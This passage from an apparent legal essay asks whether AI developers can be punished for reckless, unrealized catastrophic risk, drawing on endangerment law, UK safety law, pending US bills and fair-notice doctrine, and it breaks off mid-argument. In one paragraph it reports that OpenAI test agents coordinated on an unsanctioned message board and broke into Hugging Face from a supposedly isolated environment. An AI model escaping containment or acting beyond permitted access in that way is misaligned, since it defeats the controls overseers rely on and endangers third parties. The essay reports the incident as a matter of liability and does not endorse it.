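Even if a legislature extended attempt liability to recklessness, the penalties would not match Weil's calculation. Under the grading rules, an attempt carries either the same penalty as the completed crime or one reduced by a fixed amount, with little regard to how likely the crime was to succeed. In California, a gunman whose shot had an 80 percent chance of killing faces the same range of sentences as one whose shot had a 10 percent chance. If sentences were proportional to expected harm, the first gunman's would be eight times as long.

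Suppose a statute set a maximum fine of $1 trillion for deliberately causing $1 trillion of damage. California's rule would allow a fine of up to $500 billion for an attempt, even if the attempt had only a 0.2 percent chance of succeeding and therefore an expected cost of $2 billion. The ordinary law of attempt would allow no fine for a developer that took the same risk without intending the damage.

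The Pennsylvania provision in Counsel Stack's *Pennsylvania Statutes* generally grades attempts like completed crimes, but a court may dismiss a case if success was so unlikely that neither the conduct nor the offender is a public danger. This could help a man who tries to open a safe with incantations, but it would be little help to someone who tried to kill 100,000 people by a method with a one in 500 chance of working. If the court did not dismiss the case, the small probability would not lower the grade of the offence.

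A legislature that applied California's method to reckless executives would give them half the sentence for reckless homicide. If the full sentence were ten years, the ordinary maximum for manslaughter in the Model Penal Code, an executive would face five. The sentence would be the same whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2 percent or 2 percent, while Weil's charge would be ten times larger at 2 percent.

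## Crimes of endangerment as a model for punishing AI risk

If a person acts recklessly but hurts nobody, prosecutors can rarely charge her with an attempt, but in most American states they can charge her with reckless endangerment. They do not have to prove that she hurt anyone or wanted to, so endangerment offences are a closer precedent than attempts for punishing a developer that recklessly releases a dangerous AI system.

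### Reckless endangerment

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code applies to anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious bodily injury. Pennsylvania adopted the same words (WomensLaw, *2705. Recklessly endangering another person*). In New York, recklessly creating a "substantial risk of serious physical injury" is a misdemeanor (New York State Senate, *Reckless endangerment in the second degree*, 2014). The felony version requires a "grave risk of death" and "depraved indifference to human life" (New York State Senate, *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*).

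New York's highest court considered the difference between first- and second-degree reckless endangerment in *People v. Feingold* (2006). A man had tried to kill himself by filling his Manhattan apartment with gas. A spark set off an explosion that damaged neighbouring apartments, though nobody was seriously hurt. The trial judge found that he had been reckless but not depravedly indifferent to his neighbours, so the higher court reduced his conviction to the second degree, a misdemeanor. The grade of the offence depended on his attitude rather than the size of the explosion. By that reasoning, a developer that worried about safety and spent heavily on it would probably be guilty of the misdemeanor at most, however many people it endangered.

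The Hugging Face break-in would be hard to prosecute under any of these statutes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarizes METR's finding that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the agents might have put somebody in danger of death or serious injury, which is difficult to show when they broke into a company that hosts AI models. The firm also calls the test environment "purportedly isolated". If the people running the test believed it was isolated, they did not consciously disregard the risk of an escape.

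States also differ on whether the danger has to be real. A Pennsylvania appeals court held in 1978 that pointing an unloaded gun at someone was not reckless endangerment, because it created fear but no danger. By that reasoning, a developer could not be guilty if its system was never capable of hurting anyone, even if everyone at the company thought it was. The Model Penal Code is stricter about guns, presuming recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, whether or not he believed it was loaded.

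### How likely the harm must be

*People v. Hall* (2000) is the leading case on how probable a harm must be for the risk to count as substantial. In 1997 Nathan Hall, an off-duty ski lift operator at Vail, skied too fast to control himself and killed another skier. Two lower courts threw out the manslaughter charge because a death had not been more likely than not. The Colorado Supreme Court reinstated it, holding that a risk well below 50 percent can be substantial if the possible harm is grave enough. The court gave the example of Russian roulette, where the chance of death is one in six. A jury later convicted Hall of the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide.

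Hall was charged with causing a death, but Colorado's endangerment statute, as quoted by Shouse Law Group, also uses the phrase "substantial risk". The chance that a fast skier will kill someone on a given run is presumably far below one in six, but the court still thought a jury should decide. So a 0.2 percent chance of killing 100,000 people could well be substantial. However, Hall's judges knew that someone had died, which may have made the risk look larger to them than it would to a jury considering a catastrophe that did not happen.

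The words "another person" raise a different problem. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 100,000 of the world's eight billion people, and anyone might be among them. A 0.2 percent chance of it gives each person about a one in 40 million chance of dying, so no individual faces a substantial risk. A prosecutor could reply that someone who fires into a crowd endangers people even if each of them will probably escape, and that the law has never required the victim's name in advance. That seems right, but applying it to AI stretches an offence that legislators wrote with guns and cars in mind. The problem doesn't arise if the catastrophe is human extinction, because everyone's chance of dying is then one in 500.

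### Risking catastrophe

Section 220.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanor to recklessly create a risk of catastrophe. It covers risks created by explosion, fire, flood, avalanche, the collapse of a building, the release of poison gas or radioactive material, or any other means of causing "potentially widespread injury or damage". Pennsylvania's version, section 3302, makes the same conduct a felony punishable by up to seven years in prison.

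Prosecutors have used Pennsylvania's offence of risking a catastrophe against people running a business. In 2000 a Philadelphia pier with a nightclub on it collapsed, killing three women. The state's highest court later allowed the charge to go ahead against the pier's owner and the club's operator, who had allegedly kept the club open despite warnings that the pier was failing. A developer that kept a system running after its own engineers warned of a disaster would be in a similar position, and the charge would not depend on anyone having died.

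A developer's lawyers would argue that an AI system is not a "dangerous means" under the statute. The catch-all wording looks broad enough to include one, but courts often interpret such wording by the examples that precede it, which here are all physical forces. Courts also tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

New Jersey's law avoids this argument. According to New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005), a model instruction for juries, the state has to prove only that the defendant recklessly created a risk of widespread injury or damage. Doing so is a crime "even if no such injury or damage occurs". The statute counts serious injury to five or more people as widespread, so a threat to 100,000 people would qualify, although it would carry no heavier penalty than a threat to five. This is probably the existing American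 crime that best fits a reckless release.

Pennsylvania also punishes people who fail to stop a catastrophe. According to PocketLaw's *Failure to prevent catastrophe*, the offence covers anyone who "did or assented to the act causing or threatening the catastrophe" and then knowingly or recklessly fails to take reasonable measures against it. An executive who approved a release without knowing of any danger, learned of it a month later and left the system running could be guilty. That would give executives a reason to withdraw a dangerous system early, whereas the ordinary law of attempt gives them little reason to do so.

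### Drunk driving

Most American states make it a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more. Prosecutors have to prove that the person drove with that much alcohol in their blood, but not that doing so endangered anyone.

The philosopher Antony Duff defends endangerment offences in *Criminalizing Endangerment* (2005). He argues that if preventing deaths is a good reason to criminalize killing, it is also a reason to criminalize conduct that creates a risk of death. Laws such as those against drunk driving need some further defence, because they also convict people who could have driven home safely. Duff answers that people are poor judges of whether they are the exception. Other road users have no reason to trust a driver's own judgment that she is safe to drive after four drinks.

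The endangerment model applies well to AI developers. Suppose the law required them to keep test agents off the public internet, and one developer ignored the rule because its engineers were sure of their own containment system. The developer would deserve some punishment even if the engineers turned out to be right, since the public had no way of knowing that they were.

Duff is more cautious about dangers that depend on someone else's later wrongdoing. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers on its own endangers patients directly. A model that tells a terrorist how to make a pathogen endangers people only if the terrorist decides to use the information, so it is harder to justify treating the developer as a criminal.

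In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (September 2026), the economist Dean Baker applies the comparison with drunk driving to AI executives. He argues that the law jails drunk drivers because they hugely increase the chance of an accident, and that companies testing AI without proper safeguards should face the same standard. Taken literally, this would allow punishment before anything went wrong. But Baker's hypothetical cases all involve actual harm, such as a hacked traffic system that causes fatal crashes or falsified trial data that gets a dangerous drug approved. He mentions one real near miss, in which a mistaken AI report led the US Navy to send helicopters to board a Chinese cargo ship before someone checked the information. He attributes the escape to luck but does not propose charging anyone over it.

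Baker also asks readers to set aside extinction, which he considers millions of times less likely than his other examples. So his comparison supports punishing dangerous conduct without waiting for harm, but his proposal mostly concerns harm that has occurred. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026), an opinion piece from the same week, likewise asks whether executives would be more careful if they faced prosecution whenever their systems committed a cyberattack.

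The comparison with drunk driving is weakest on evidence. In *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?* (2001), Steven Levitt and Jack Porter used records of fatal crashes to estimate that a drunk driver imposes at least 30 cents of expected harm on other people per mile. Because police catch so few drunk drivers, they calculated that the penalty would have to be worth about $8,000 per arrest to make drivers bear the full cost. Weil wants juries to do a similar calculation for AI, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to base it on. There is also no equivalent of the 0.08 percent blood alcohol limit to mark when a model becomes dangerous. Another difference is that the abilities that make an AI system dangerous are often the ones that make it useful, whereas alcohol adds nothing to the value of a journey.

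### The British safety law

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to avoid exposing the public to health or safety risks, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Prosecutors have to prove the exposure, but they do not need to prove that anyone at the company knew of the danger. The employer then has to show that it could not reasonably have done more.

The trustees of London's Science Museum broke this law by failing to maintain an air-conditioning cooling tower. Legionella, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, can grow in such towers and drift into the street. Prosecutors did not prove that anybody had caught the disease or breathed in the bacteria. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 1993, holding that a risk means a possibility of danger and that prosecutors needed to show only that the bacteria might have been there. The ruling is almost the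 opposite of Pennsylvania's on the unloaded gun, and it suits AI much better because a developer often cannot tell what its system is capable of.

In 2008 the House of Lords added that the Act does not apply to trivial or fanciful risks. A developer would find it hard to call an AI catastrophe fanciful if its chief executive had put the chance at 25 percent. It would also struggle to excuse skipping the $500 million precaution in the earlier example, which would have prevented $1 billion of expected harm. British courts generally accept that a precaution was not reasonably practicable only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. It is less clear whether the Act could require a developer to withhold a system that no affordable precaution would make safe.

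The Sentencing Council's guideline, which took effect in 2016, tells judges in England and Wales how to set the fine. They assess how blameworthy the company was, how serious the harm it risked was, and how likely that harm was. The last two determine a harm category from 1 to 4, and the starting point then depends on turnover. For a large organisation, meaning one with a turnover of at least £50 million, the starting points for risking a death are:

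| Likelihood of death | Harm category | Medium culpability | High culpability | Very high culpability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | £1.3 million | £2.4 million | £4 million |
| Medium | 2 | £600,000 | £1.1 million | £2 million |
| Low | 3 | £300,000 | £540,000 | £1 million |

Suppose a developer with a turnover of £10 billion ignores its employees' warnings and runs a test that has a 0.2 percent chance of killing 100,000 people. Ignoring the warnings suggests high culpability, but a judge would probably call the likelihood of harm low, which gives a fine of £540,000. Exposing many people to the danger can move the offence up a category, raising the fine to £1.1 million. An early guilty plea would then reduce it by a third, to about £733,000.

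The judge would then have to ask whether this was enough. The guideline says a fine should have a real economic impact on management and shareholders, and it lets judges go beyond the usual range when a company's turnover far exceeds £50 million. In a 2015 case about water pollution, the Court of Appeal said that the worst environmental offences by very large companies could justify fines of a year's pre-tax profit, even if that came to more than £100 million. A developer's fine could therefore be higher than £733,000.

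The guideline already does much of what a penalty for AI risk would have to do, and judges use it without calculating an expected cost. But its scale is very compressed. At high culpability, the starting point for a high likelihood of death is less than five times that for a low likelihood. An increase from 0.02 to 0.2 percent would probably make no difference, because both likelihoods are low. Death is also in the top tier of seriousness, so the guideline has no higher tier for 100,000 deaths, only an adjustment for the number of people exposed.

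### Husak's limits

Douglas Husak, a philosopher at Rutgers, thinks legislatures create far too many crimes, and he is especially suspicious of those that punish people for harm that might have happened. In *Overcriminalization* (2008), he sets four conditions for such offences. The risk must be substantial. The law must reduce the chance of the harm. The harm must be something the state could punish people for causing deliberately. The offender must be culpable with regard to that harm, not just for breaking a rule.

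A law against recklessly risking an AI catastrophe easily meets the condition about deliberate harm, since the state may clearly punish deliberate mass killing. Whether the risk is substantial depends on the system. The condition about prevention is harder to meet, because prosecuting one developer does little good if a more careless rival in another country releases a similar system a month later. The law would still meet this condition if the precautions it encouraged made an accident at home less likely.

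The culpability condition rules out much more, including Weil's charge when the developer could not have known of the danger. It also casts doubt on the British Act, under which a company can be convicted without proof that anyone there was aware of the risk. Husak has also argued that drunk driving is a less serious offence than most people assume, partly because a single trip rarely hurts anyone. Baker would have to explain why the same point does not apply to a single AI release. He could say that the possible harm is vastly greater, but that is less convincing when he wants to leave extinction out of the discussion.

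Husak's worry about overreach is serious for a crime as vague as "risking an AI catastrophe". Almost any frontier release might qualify, so prosecutors would have wide discretion over which companies to charge. Baker himself does not trust the current Justice Department to act in the public interest and predicts that it would use a prosecution to extract a payoff. He hopes state prosecutors would do better. A narrower offence, such as releasing a system after it has failed a required safety test, would be safer.

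### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Congress has been considering a narrower approach. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an AI agent acts on its own. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be legally responsible.

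Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley announced on 1 October 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

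According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create criminal and civil liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also prosecute operators and developers for attempting or conspiring to commit hacking crimes. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

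The words "should have known" would allow criminal punishment for negligence, which Husak would reject unless the negligence were very serious. Hawley's own account seems to require greater fault. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that the bill would make companies liable for reckless design, and quoted him on products that cause "significant harm and damage", such as an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room.

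The bill probably would not reach a developer whose agents had done no damage. As 葉 describes it, the rule for operators requires damage or loss, while the rule for developers mentions only missing safeguards and the ability to hack. On a literal reading, a developer could break that rule before its agent had hacked anyone. But LaCasse describes penalties for developers whose agents have carried out hacks, and Hawley seems to have the same cases in mind. The provision on attempts could cover a failed break-in, though prosecutors would ordinarily have to prove that a person intended it.

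The Hugging Face incident would probably count under either reading, because federal hacking law treats the cost of investigating a break-in as a loss. But OpenAI would be held responsible for the intrusion, not for any larger disaster the agents might have caused.

Other proposals from the same weeks would also hold developers liable only for harm that has occurred. Stanciuc reports that a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. According to LaCasse, Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor, recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyber incidents.

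### Penalties and proof

Ordinary fines for endangerment are tiny compared with Weil's $2 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act, a different kind of bill that would let the government pause or shut down dangerous AI systems, includes penalties on the right scale. Its fines would be up to $20 million a day, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*.

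| Sanction | Maximum fine | What it would take to reach $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code misdemeanor | $1,000 | 2 million fines |
| Pennsylvania, risking catastrophe | $15,000 | About 133,000 fines |
| British guideline, top of the usual range | £10 million | Roughly 150 fines |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million a day | 100 days |

As an exception to its ordinary limits on fines, the Model Penal Code allows a court to fine an offender up to twice what it gained from the crime. New York and Pennsylvania have similar rules. If a reckless release earned a developer $3 billion, the maximum fine would be $6 billion, three times Weil's charge. If a court counted only the $500 million the developer saved by skipping a precaution, the maximum would be $1 billion. Fines that large would matter to a developer worth $50 billion, but the maximum depends on the developer's gain, not on the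 danger it created. A developer that risked the same catastrophe but gained nothing would face only the ordinary fine.

Prison may be the more useful penalty in these laws. A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has too little to lose financially to be deterred, but its executives can still face seven years in prison, which insurance cannot cover.

Endangerment law is a good precedent for punishing a reckless developer, even if no near miss has occurred. It is a much weaker precedent for a charge exactly proportional to the risk, or for punishing a developer that neither knew of a danger nor broke any safety duty.

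It would also be hard to get a conviction. Suppose half the experts at a trial think a release had a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the other half think the chance was one in a million. Someone who trusted both groups equally would put the chance at about 1 percent, and on Weil's method the developer would owe $10 billion. A criminal jury that found both groups equally credible would have to acquit, because it could not be sure beyond reasonable doubt that there was a substantial risk. Drunk driving laws avoid this problem by requiring prosecutors to prove the driver's blood alcohol level instead of the odds of a crash. A legislature could do the same for AI by making it a crime to leave test agents connected to the internet, or to release a system that has failed a required test, but it would have to pass those laws before the developer acted.

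## Fair notice and punishment under rules made afterwards

If a law forbids releasing a system that has failed a required test, developers know in advance what to avoid. Weil's risk charge might not give them that notice. If a state court adopted it in the first near-miss case to reach trial, the developer would learn only from the verdict that its conduct was punishable and that it owed $2 billion, although it had broken no announced rule. It could object to the lack of warning even if it deserved to pay.

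### The legality principle

The objection relies on the legality principle, which lawyers often state as "no crime and no punishment without law". In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, such as by keeping his rules secret or applying them to past acts. Fuller thought law works by giving people rules to follow, and nobody can follow a rule that does not exist yet.

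The principle is also a matter of fairness, because on Hart's view punishment is fair only if people have had an opportunity to avoid it, and it restrains officials. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), Justice Stevens warned that legislators under political pressure may use retroactive laws for "retribution against unpopular groups or individuals". AI developers could easily become such a group after a frightening near miss.

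Deterrence theorists have their own reason to want notice. Weil writes that the expectation of liability, not the award itself, shapes a company's decisions. A charge that nobody expected cannot have made the developer that pays it more careful, and can only serve as a warning to other developers.

The principle does not protect people from every change in the law. Fuller wrote that if it did, the law "would be ossified forever". If a new statute bans running a model from next year, punishing a developer that keeps running it is not retroactive, even if the developer spent billions training the model. But if the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, before the statute passed, it could not take them back, and punishing it for that release would be retroactive.

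### What American law requires

The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001) quotes the classic list of forbidden laws: those that, after the event, make an innocent act criminal, make a crime more serious, increase its punishment or let prosecutors convict on less evidence. If Congress passed the AI Agent Accountability Act in 2027, prosecutors could not charge OpenAI with the Act's new crimes over the July 2026 break-in.

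Civil statutes are less restricted. A colleague repeatedly harassed Barbara Landgraf at the Texas plant where she worked. The law at the time gave her no right to damages. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed a statute that let victims of deliberate discrimination claim compensatory and punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply it to her case because Congress had not made clear that it covered past conduct. The Court added that imposing punitive damages retroactively would raise "a serious constitutional question".

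The harassment was already illegal when it happened, and only the damages were new. A developer that had been negligent under ordinary tort law would be in much the same position if a legislature later added a risk charge. The Court accepted that increasing the burden afterwards is somewhat unfair even when the conduct was reprehensible. Justice Blackmun, the only dissenter, answered that nobody has a right to do wrong, but he expressed no opinion on punitive damages.

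Judges who change judge-made law have more freedom. In May 1994 Wilbert Rogers stabbed a man in the heart, and the man died 15 months later. Under an old rule, a killing was murder only if the victim died within a year and a day. Tennessee's highest court abolished the rule in Rogers's own case and upheld his conviction. The US Supreme Court allowed this by five votes to four, holding that such a change is unconstitutional only if it is "unexpected and indefensible" in light of earlier law. Most of the states that had recently considered the rule had dropped it, and Tennessee's courts had mentioned it three times in reported cases and never relied on it.

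Weil's charge would do worse on this test. American courts still require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil concedes that there is no precedent for calculating them from unrealized risks. Scholars have long criticized the requirement, but in *Rogers* other states had abolished the old rule. *Rogers* concerned a criminal conviction, so its test would not automatically apply to a civil suit, but a developer facing a $2 billion punishment could fairly ask for similar protection.

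The most relevant decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), about the repainted car. Alabama's highest court had already cut Dr. Gore's punitive award from $4 million to $2 million. The Supreme Court threw out the smaller sum because a defendant should have fair notice of both the conduct that may be punished and "the severity of the penalty." BMW sold repaired cars as new, without mentioning the repairs, only if they had cost no more than 3 percent of the car's price. That limit matched the strictest state disclosure laws then in force. Alabama's maximum civil penalty for deceptive trade practices was $2,000, and a jury in a similar Alabama case had awarded no punitive damages. None of this would have led BMW to expect a penalty of millions of dollars, and the Court held that a large corporation has as much right to notice as anyone else.

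### Notice of the duty, the risk and the sum

A developer may not know that it has a duty, how much risk the duty allows, or what a breach will cost.

A negligent developer has a weak claim that it lacked fair notice, since tort law has long required reasonable care. But under strict liability, a developer could still face a punitive charge even if it took every reasonable precaution and had no reason to think it was breaking any rule.

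The permitted level of risk is much less clear. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The definition gives no probability, so a developer that puts the chance of such a disaster at 0.02 percent cannot tell whether its risk is material. This matters less if Weil's charge is a price instead of a punishment, because the developer would then owe something for any risk and would not need to know what level of risk was permitted.

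Even if Weil's formula were published, a developer still would not know how much it might owe. One reading gives $2 billion and another $20 billion, and expert witnesses could disagree even more widely about the probability. That is poor notice by the standard in *Gore*. A legislature could set a maximum or a fixed scale, but then the charge would no longer match the risk exactly, and deterrence theory requires an exact match.

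### Judging the risk in hindsight

Even a perfectly rational juror, without hindsight bias, might set the charge too high, because an accident is a reason to revise the risk estimate. Suppose the evidence at release suggested that a system was equally likely to carry a 0.2 percent or a 0.02 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer should have put the risk at 0.11 percent, for an expected cost of $1.1 billion. Suppose also that a near miss is ten times as likely if the higher figure is right. After a near miss, the juror should be about 91 percent confident in the higher figure, which raises the expected cost to about $1.84 billion. The additional $740 million or so comes from information the developer did not have at release.

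Under Weil's rule, the jury must base its estimate on what the developer should have known at the time, which gives a charge of $1.1 billion in this example. If the lawsuit uncovered a failed safety test from before the release, the jury could fairly raise its estimate.

This is the right rule, but it conflicts with one of Weil's arguments for using juries. He says jurors will be better informed than regulators because, by the time of the trial, "a specific AI system will have failed". If jurors use that information to set the amount, the developer pays for something it could not have known. If they ignore it, they lose much of their advantage over a regulator.

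Hindsight also casts doubt on Weil's assumption that juries will not consistently lean to one side. They could easily lean towards higher charges, since developers whose systems never have an accident will not be in court to bring the average down. Some jurors may lean the other way because everyone survived, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

A jury could start from a risk estimate the developer wrote before the release and ask whether its conclusions were reasonable at the time. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 already requires the most advanced developers to share their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers would have a motive to understate the risk, so the jury could not simply accept their estimates.

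### Whether developers already have notice

Developers have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they can hardly claim not to know about the danger. But they may still not know the legal consequences, just as BMW knew it was selling repainted cars as new but not how severely it could be punished. The warnings are a better reply to a developer who was reckless. Anyone who risks thousands of lives without a good reason should know that this is wrong, and in most states it is already a crime, so only the severity of the charge could surprise them.

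Another reply is that tort law always works this way. Courts decide after an accident whether the defendant took reasonable care, and nobody lists every careless act in advance. In his concurrence in *Gore*, Justice Breyer gave "reasonable care" as an example of a legal standard that need not be precise.

This is a good defence of compensation. When a driver injures a pedestrian, one of them has to bear the loss, and the pedestrian had no more warning than the driver. It is a much weaker defence of the risk charge. If the court refuses to impose the charge, nobody is left with a $2 billion loss, so there is less reason to make an unsuspecting developer pay.

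The best reply is to announce the charge in a statute, as Weil recommends. He says his case for liability is not a case for letting judges create the rules, partly because litigation may be too slow to influence developers in time. A statute that covered only deployments after a certain date would give clear notice of the duty and at least some notice of the sum. State courts can occasionally do something similar by announcing a new rule in one case and applying it only to later conduct.

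The statute should also specify whether a developer that follows all the safety regulations can still be held liable. In *Gore*, the Court thought BMW could reasonably have assumed that obeying the state disclosure laws protected it from liability. Weil opposes giving AI developers this protection. He told Filan that any new regulatory scheme should include a savings clause, a provision stating that the scheme does not displace tort law. Such a clause would give developers notice that following the regulations may not protect them from liability.

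### Penalties announced in advance

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have already set penalties that a developer can owe before anyone is hurt.

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks. Under the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), a developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report a safety incident or breaking its own framework. The penalty for breaking the framework partly solves the problem of notice about risk, because a developer cannot say it was unaware of a limit it wrote itself, but it also leaves the developer free to write a lax limit.

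New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. The terms she agreed with legislators allow higher fines for repeated violations. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose to society. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently.

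| Law | Maximum penalty | Penalties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

For a developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the European maximum is €1.5 billion. This is close to Weil's $2 billion, and the developer can calculate the European maximum from its own accounts. But the maximum depends on the company's size, so a small developer with a very dangerous system would face a much lower one.

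The American fines are much smaller. According to a California Assembly analysis, the California bill originally capped fines at $10 million, and legislators narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. That change could leave some near misses unreported. FPF's *California's SB 53* contrasts the law with a stricter earlier bill, whose penalties could reach 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

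Low fines may make it harder to impose a large risk charge. In *Gore*, the Court compared the punitive award with the civil penalties for similar misconduct. The $2 million award was 1,000 times Alabama's maximum penalty. A $2 billion charge would be 2,000 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A developer could argue that California had led it to expect a fine of $1 million. The state could reply that failing to publish a document is not comparable to endangering the public. This reply is less convincing if the developer's offence was ignoring the safety limits in its own framework, since SB 53 already sets a penalty for that.

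Congress may also replace the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal in June that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a Senate draft would also override them, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported later that month that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's larger dangers before the November elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive those elections but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. Developers therefore know which state penalties have been enacted, but not how long they will last.

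Clearer standards may come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Courts often treat industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A company that agreed to these standards and then ignored them would therefore find it hard to claim that it had no notice of its duty, though it would still not know how much a court might make it pay.

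## Punishing one developer for a risk the whole industry creates

A developer that knew its duties and broke them may still object that its rivals did the same and that a court is punishing it alone. OpenAI made a milder form of this objection in 2026. Florida had sued the company in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

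Suppose five equally reckless labs each release a system with a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion per lab. Each system also has a one in five chance of causing a near miss. Only one does, and the people it injures sue. Under deterrence theory, a court would multiply that lab's $2 billion risk charge by five, because only one in five such releases is expected to cause a near miss. The lab would pay $10 billion for the risk, while the other four would pay nothing.

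The sued lab could complain that four equally guilty firms have escaped punishment, that it is being punished for a danger its rivals helped create, or that it is in court because of bad luck or its own honesty.

### Equally guilty firms that escape

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative from non-comparative claims in *Noncomparative Justice* (1974). A runner's claim to first prize is comparative because it depends on how fast the other runners were, whereas an innocent person has a claim to stay out of prison however courts treat anyone else.

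Ernest van den Haag, an American defender of capital punishment, also thought that whether a person deserves punishment does not depend on how others are treated. Critics had objected that courts executed some murderers while sparing others who were just as guilty. In *The Ultimate Punishment* (1986), van den Haag replied that "guilt is personal", so a murderer who deserves execution deserves it no less because another got away. On this view, the sued lab cannot complain that the other four escaped, although the public can.

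The philosopher Stephen Nathanson had challenged this position a year earlier in *Does It Matter If the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?* He imagined a teacher who warns a class that plagiarists will fail. Three students plagiarize, but the teacher takes pity on two and fails only the third. The third student has been wronged, even though they deserved to fail.

Both philosophers seem to be partly right. The student deserves the grade, and the teacher is unfair to give it only to him, but the unfairness comes from the teacher's reason for sparing the others. A speeding driver has little to complain about if the camera missed other speeders, but much more if the police ignore expensive cars. Four of the labs escape because they injured nobody, not because an official chose to favour them. All five faced the same odds, though a legislature could still be at fault for making the penalty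 depend on chance when it could have charged them all.

The complaint is stronger when officials choose whom to pursue. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its position on AI safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action". On 26 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm its warning. The demand is weak evidence of favouritism, since the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI's documents and said that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify. But if officials did single out Anthropic for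 its opinions, they would be acting like Nathanson's teacher, even if the company had done something wrong.

Van den Haag's reply supports only the part of the risk charge that the sued lab deserves for its own conduct, which might be $2 billion. The other $8 billion is added only because most equally dangerous releases go unpunished. If guilt is personal, the fact that other labs escape punishment cannot justify raising the penalty any more than lowering it.

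### Total and marginal risk

Each lab's average charge was only $2 billion, the cost of its own risk, as with the ten developers in the earlier example. The $10 billion charge seems to make one lab pay for all five because it equals their combined expected cost. Under Weil's test, the jury must also consider only the defendant's system. If a jury instead applied Dario Amodei's 25 percent estimate for AI as a whole to one release, the charge would be $250 billion, and the developer could rightly say that it was paying for other people's risks.

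It is harder to say how much of the danger belongs to any one lab. The total risk is the chance that any of the five causes a catastrophe. A lab's marginal risk is the amount by which the total would fall if that lab left the industry. If the five risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 0.996 percent. The marginal risk depends on what the others do next:

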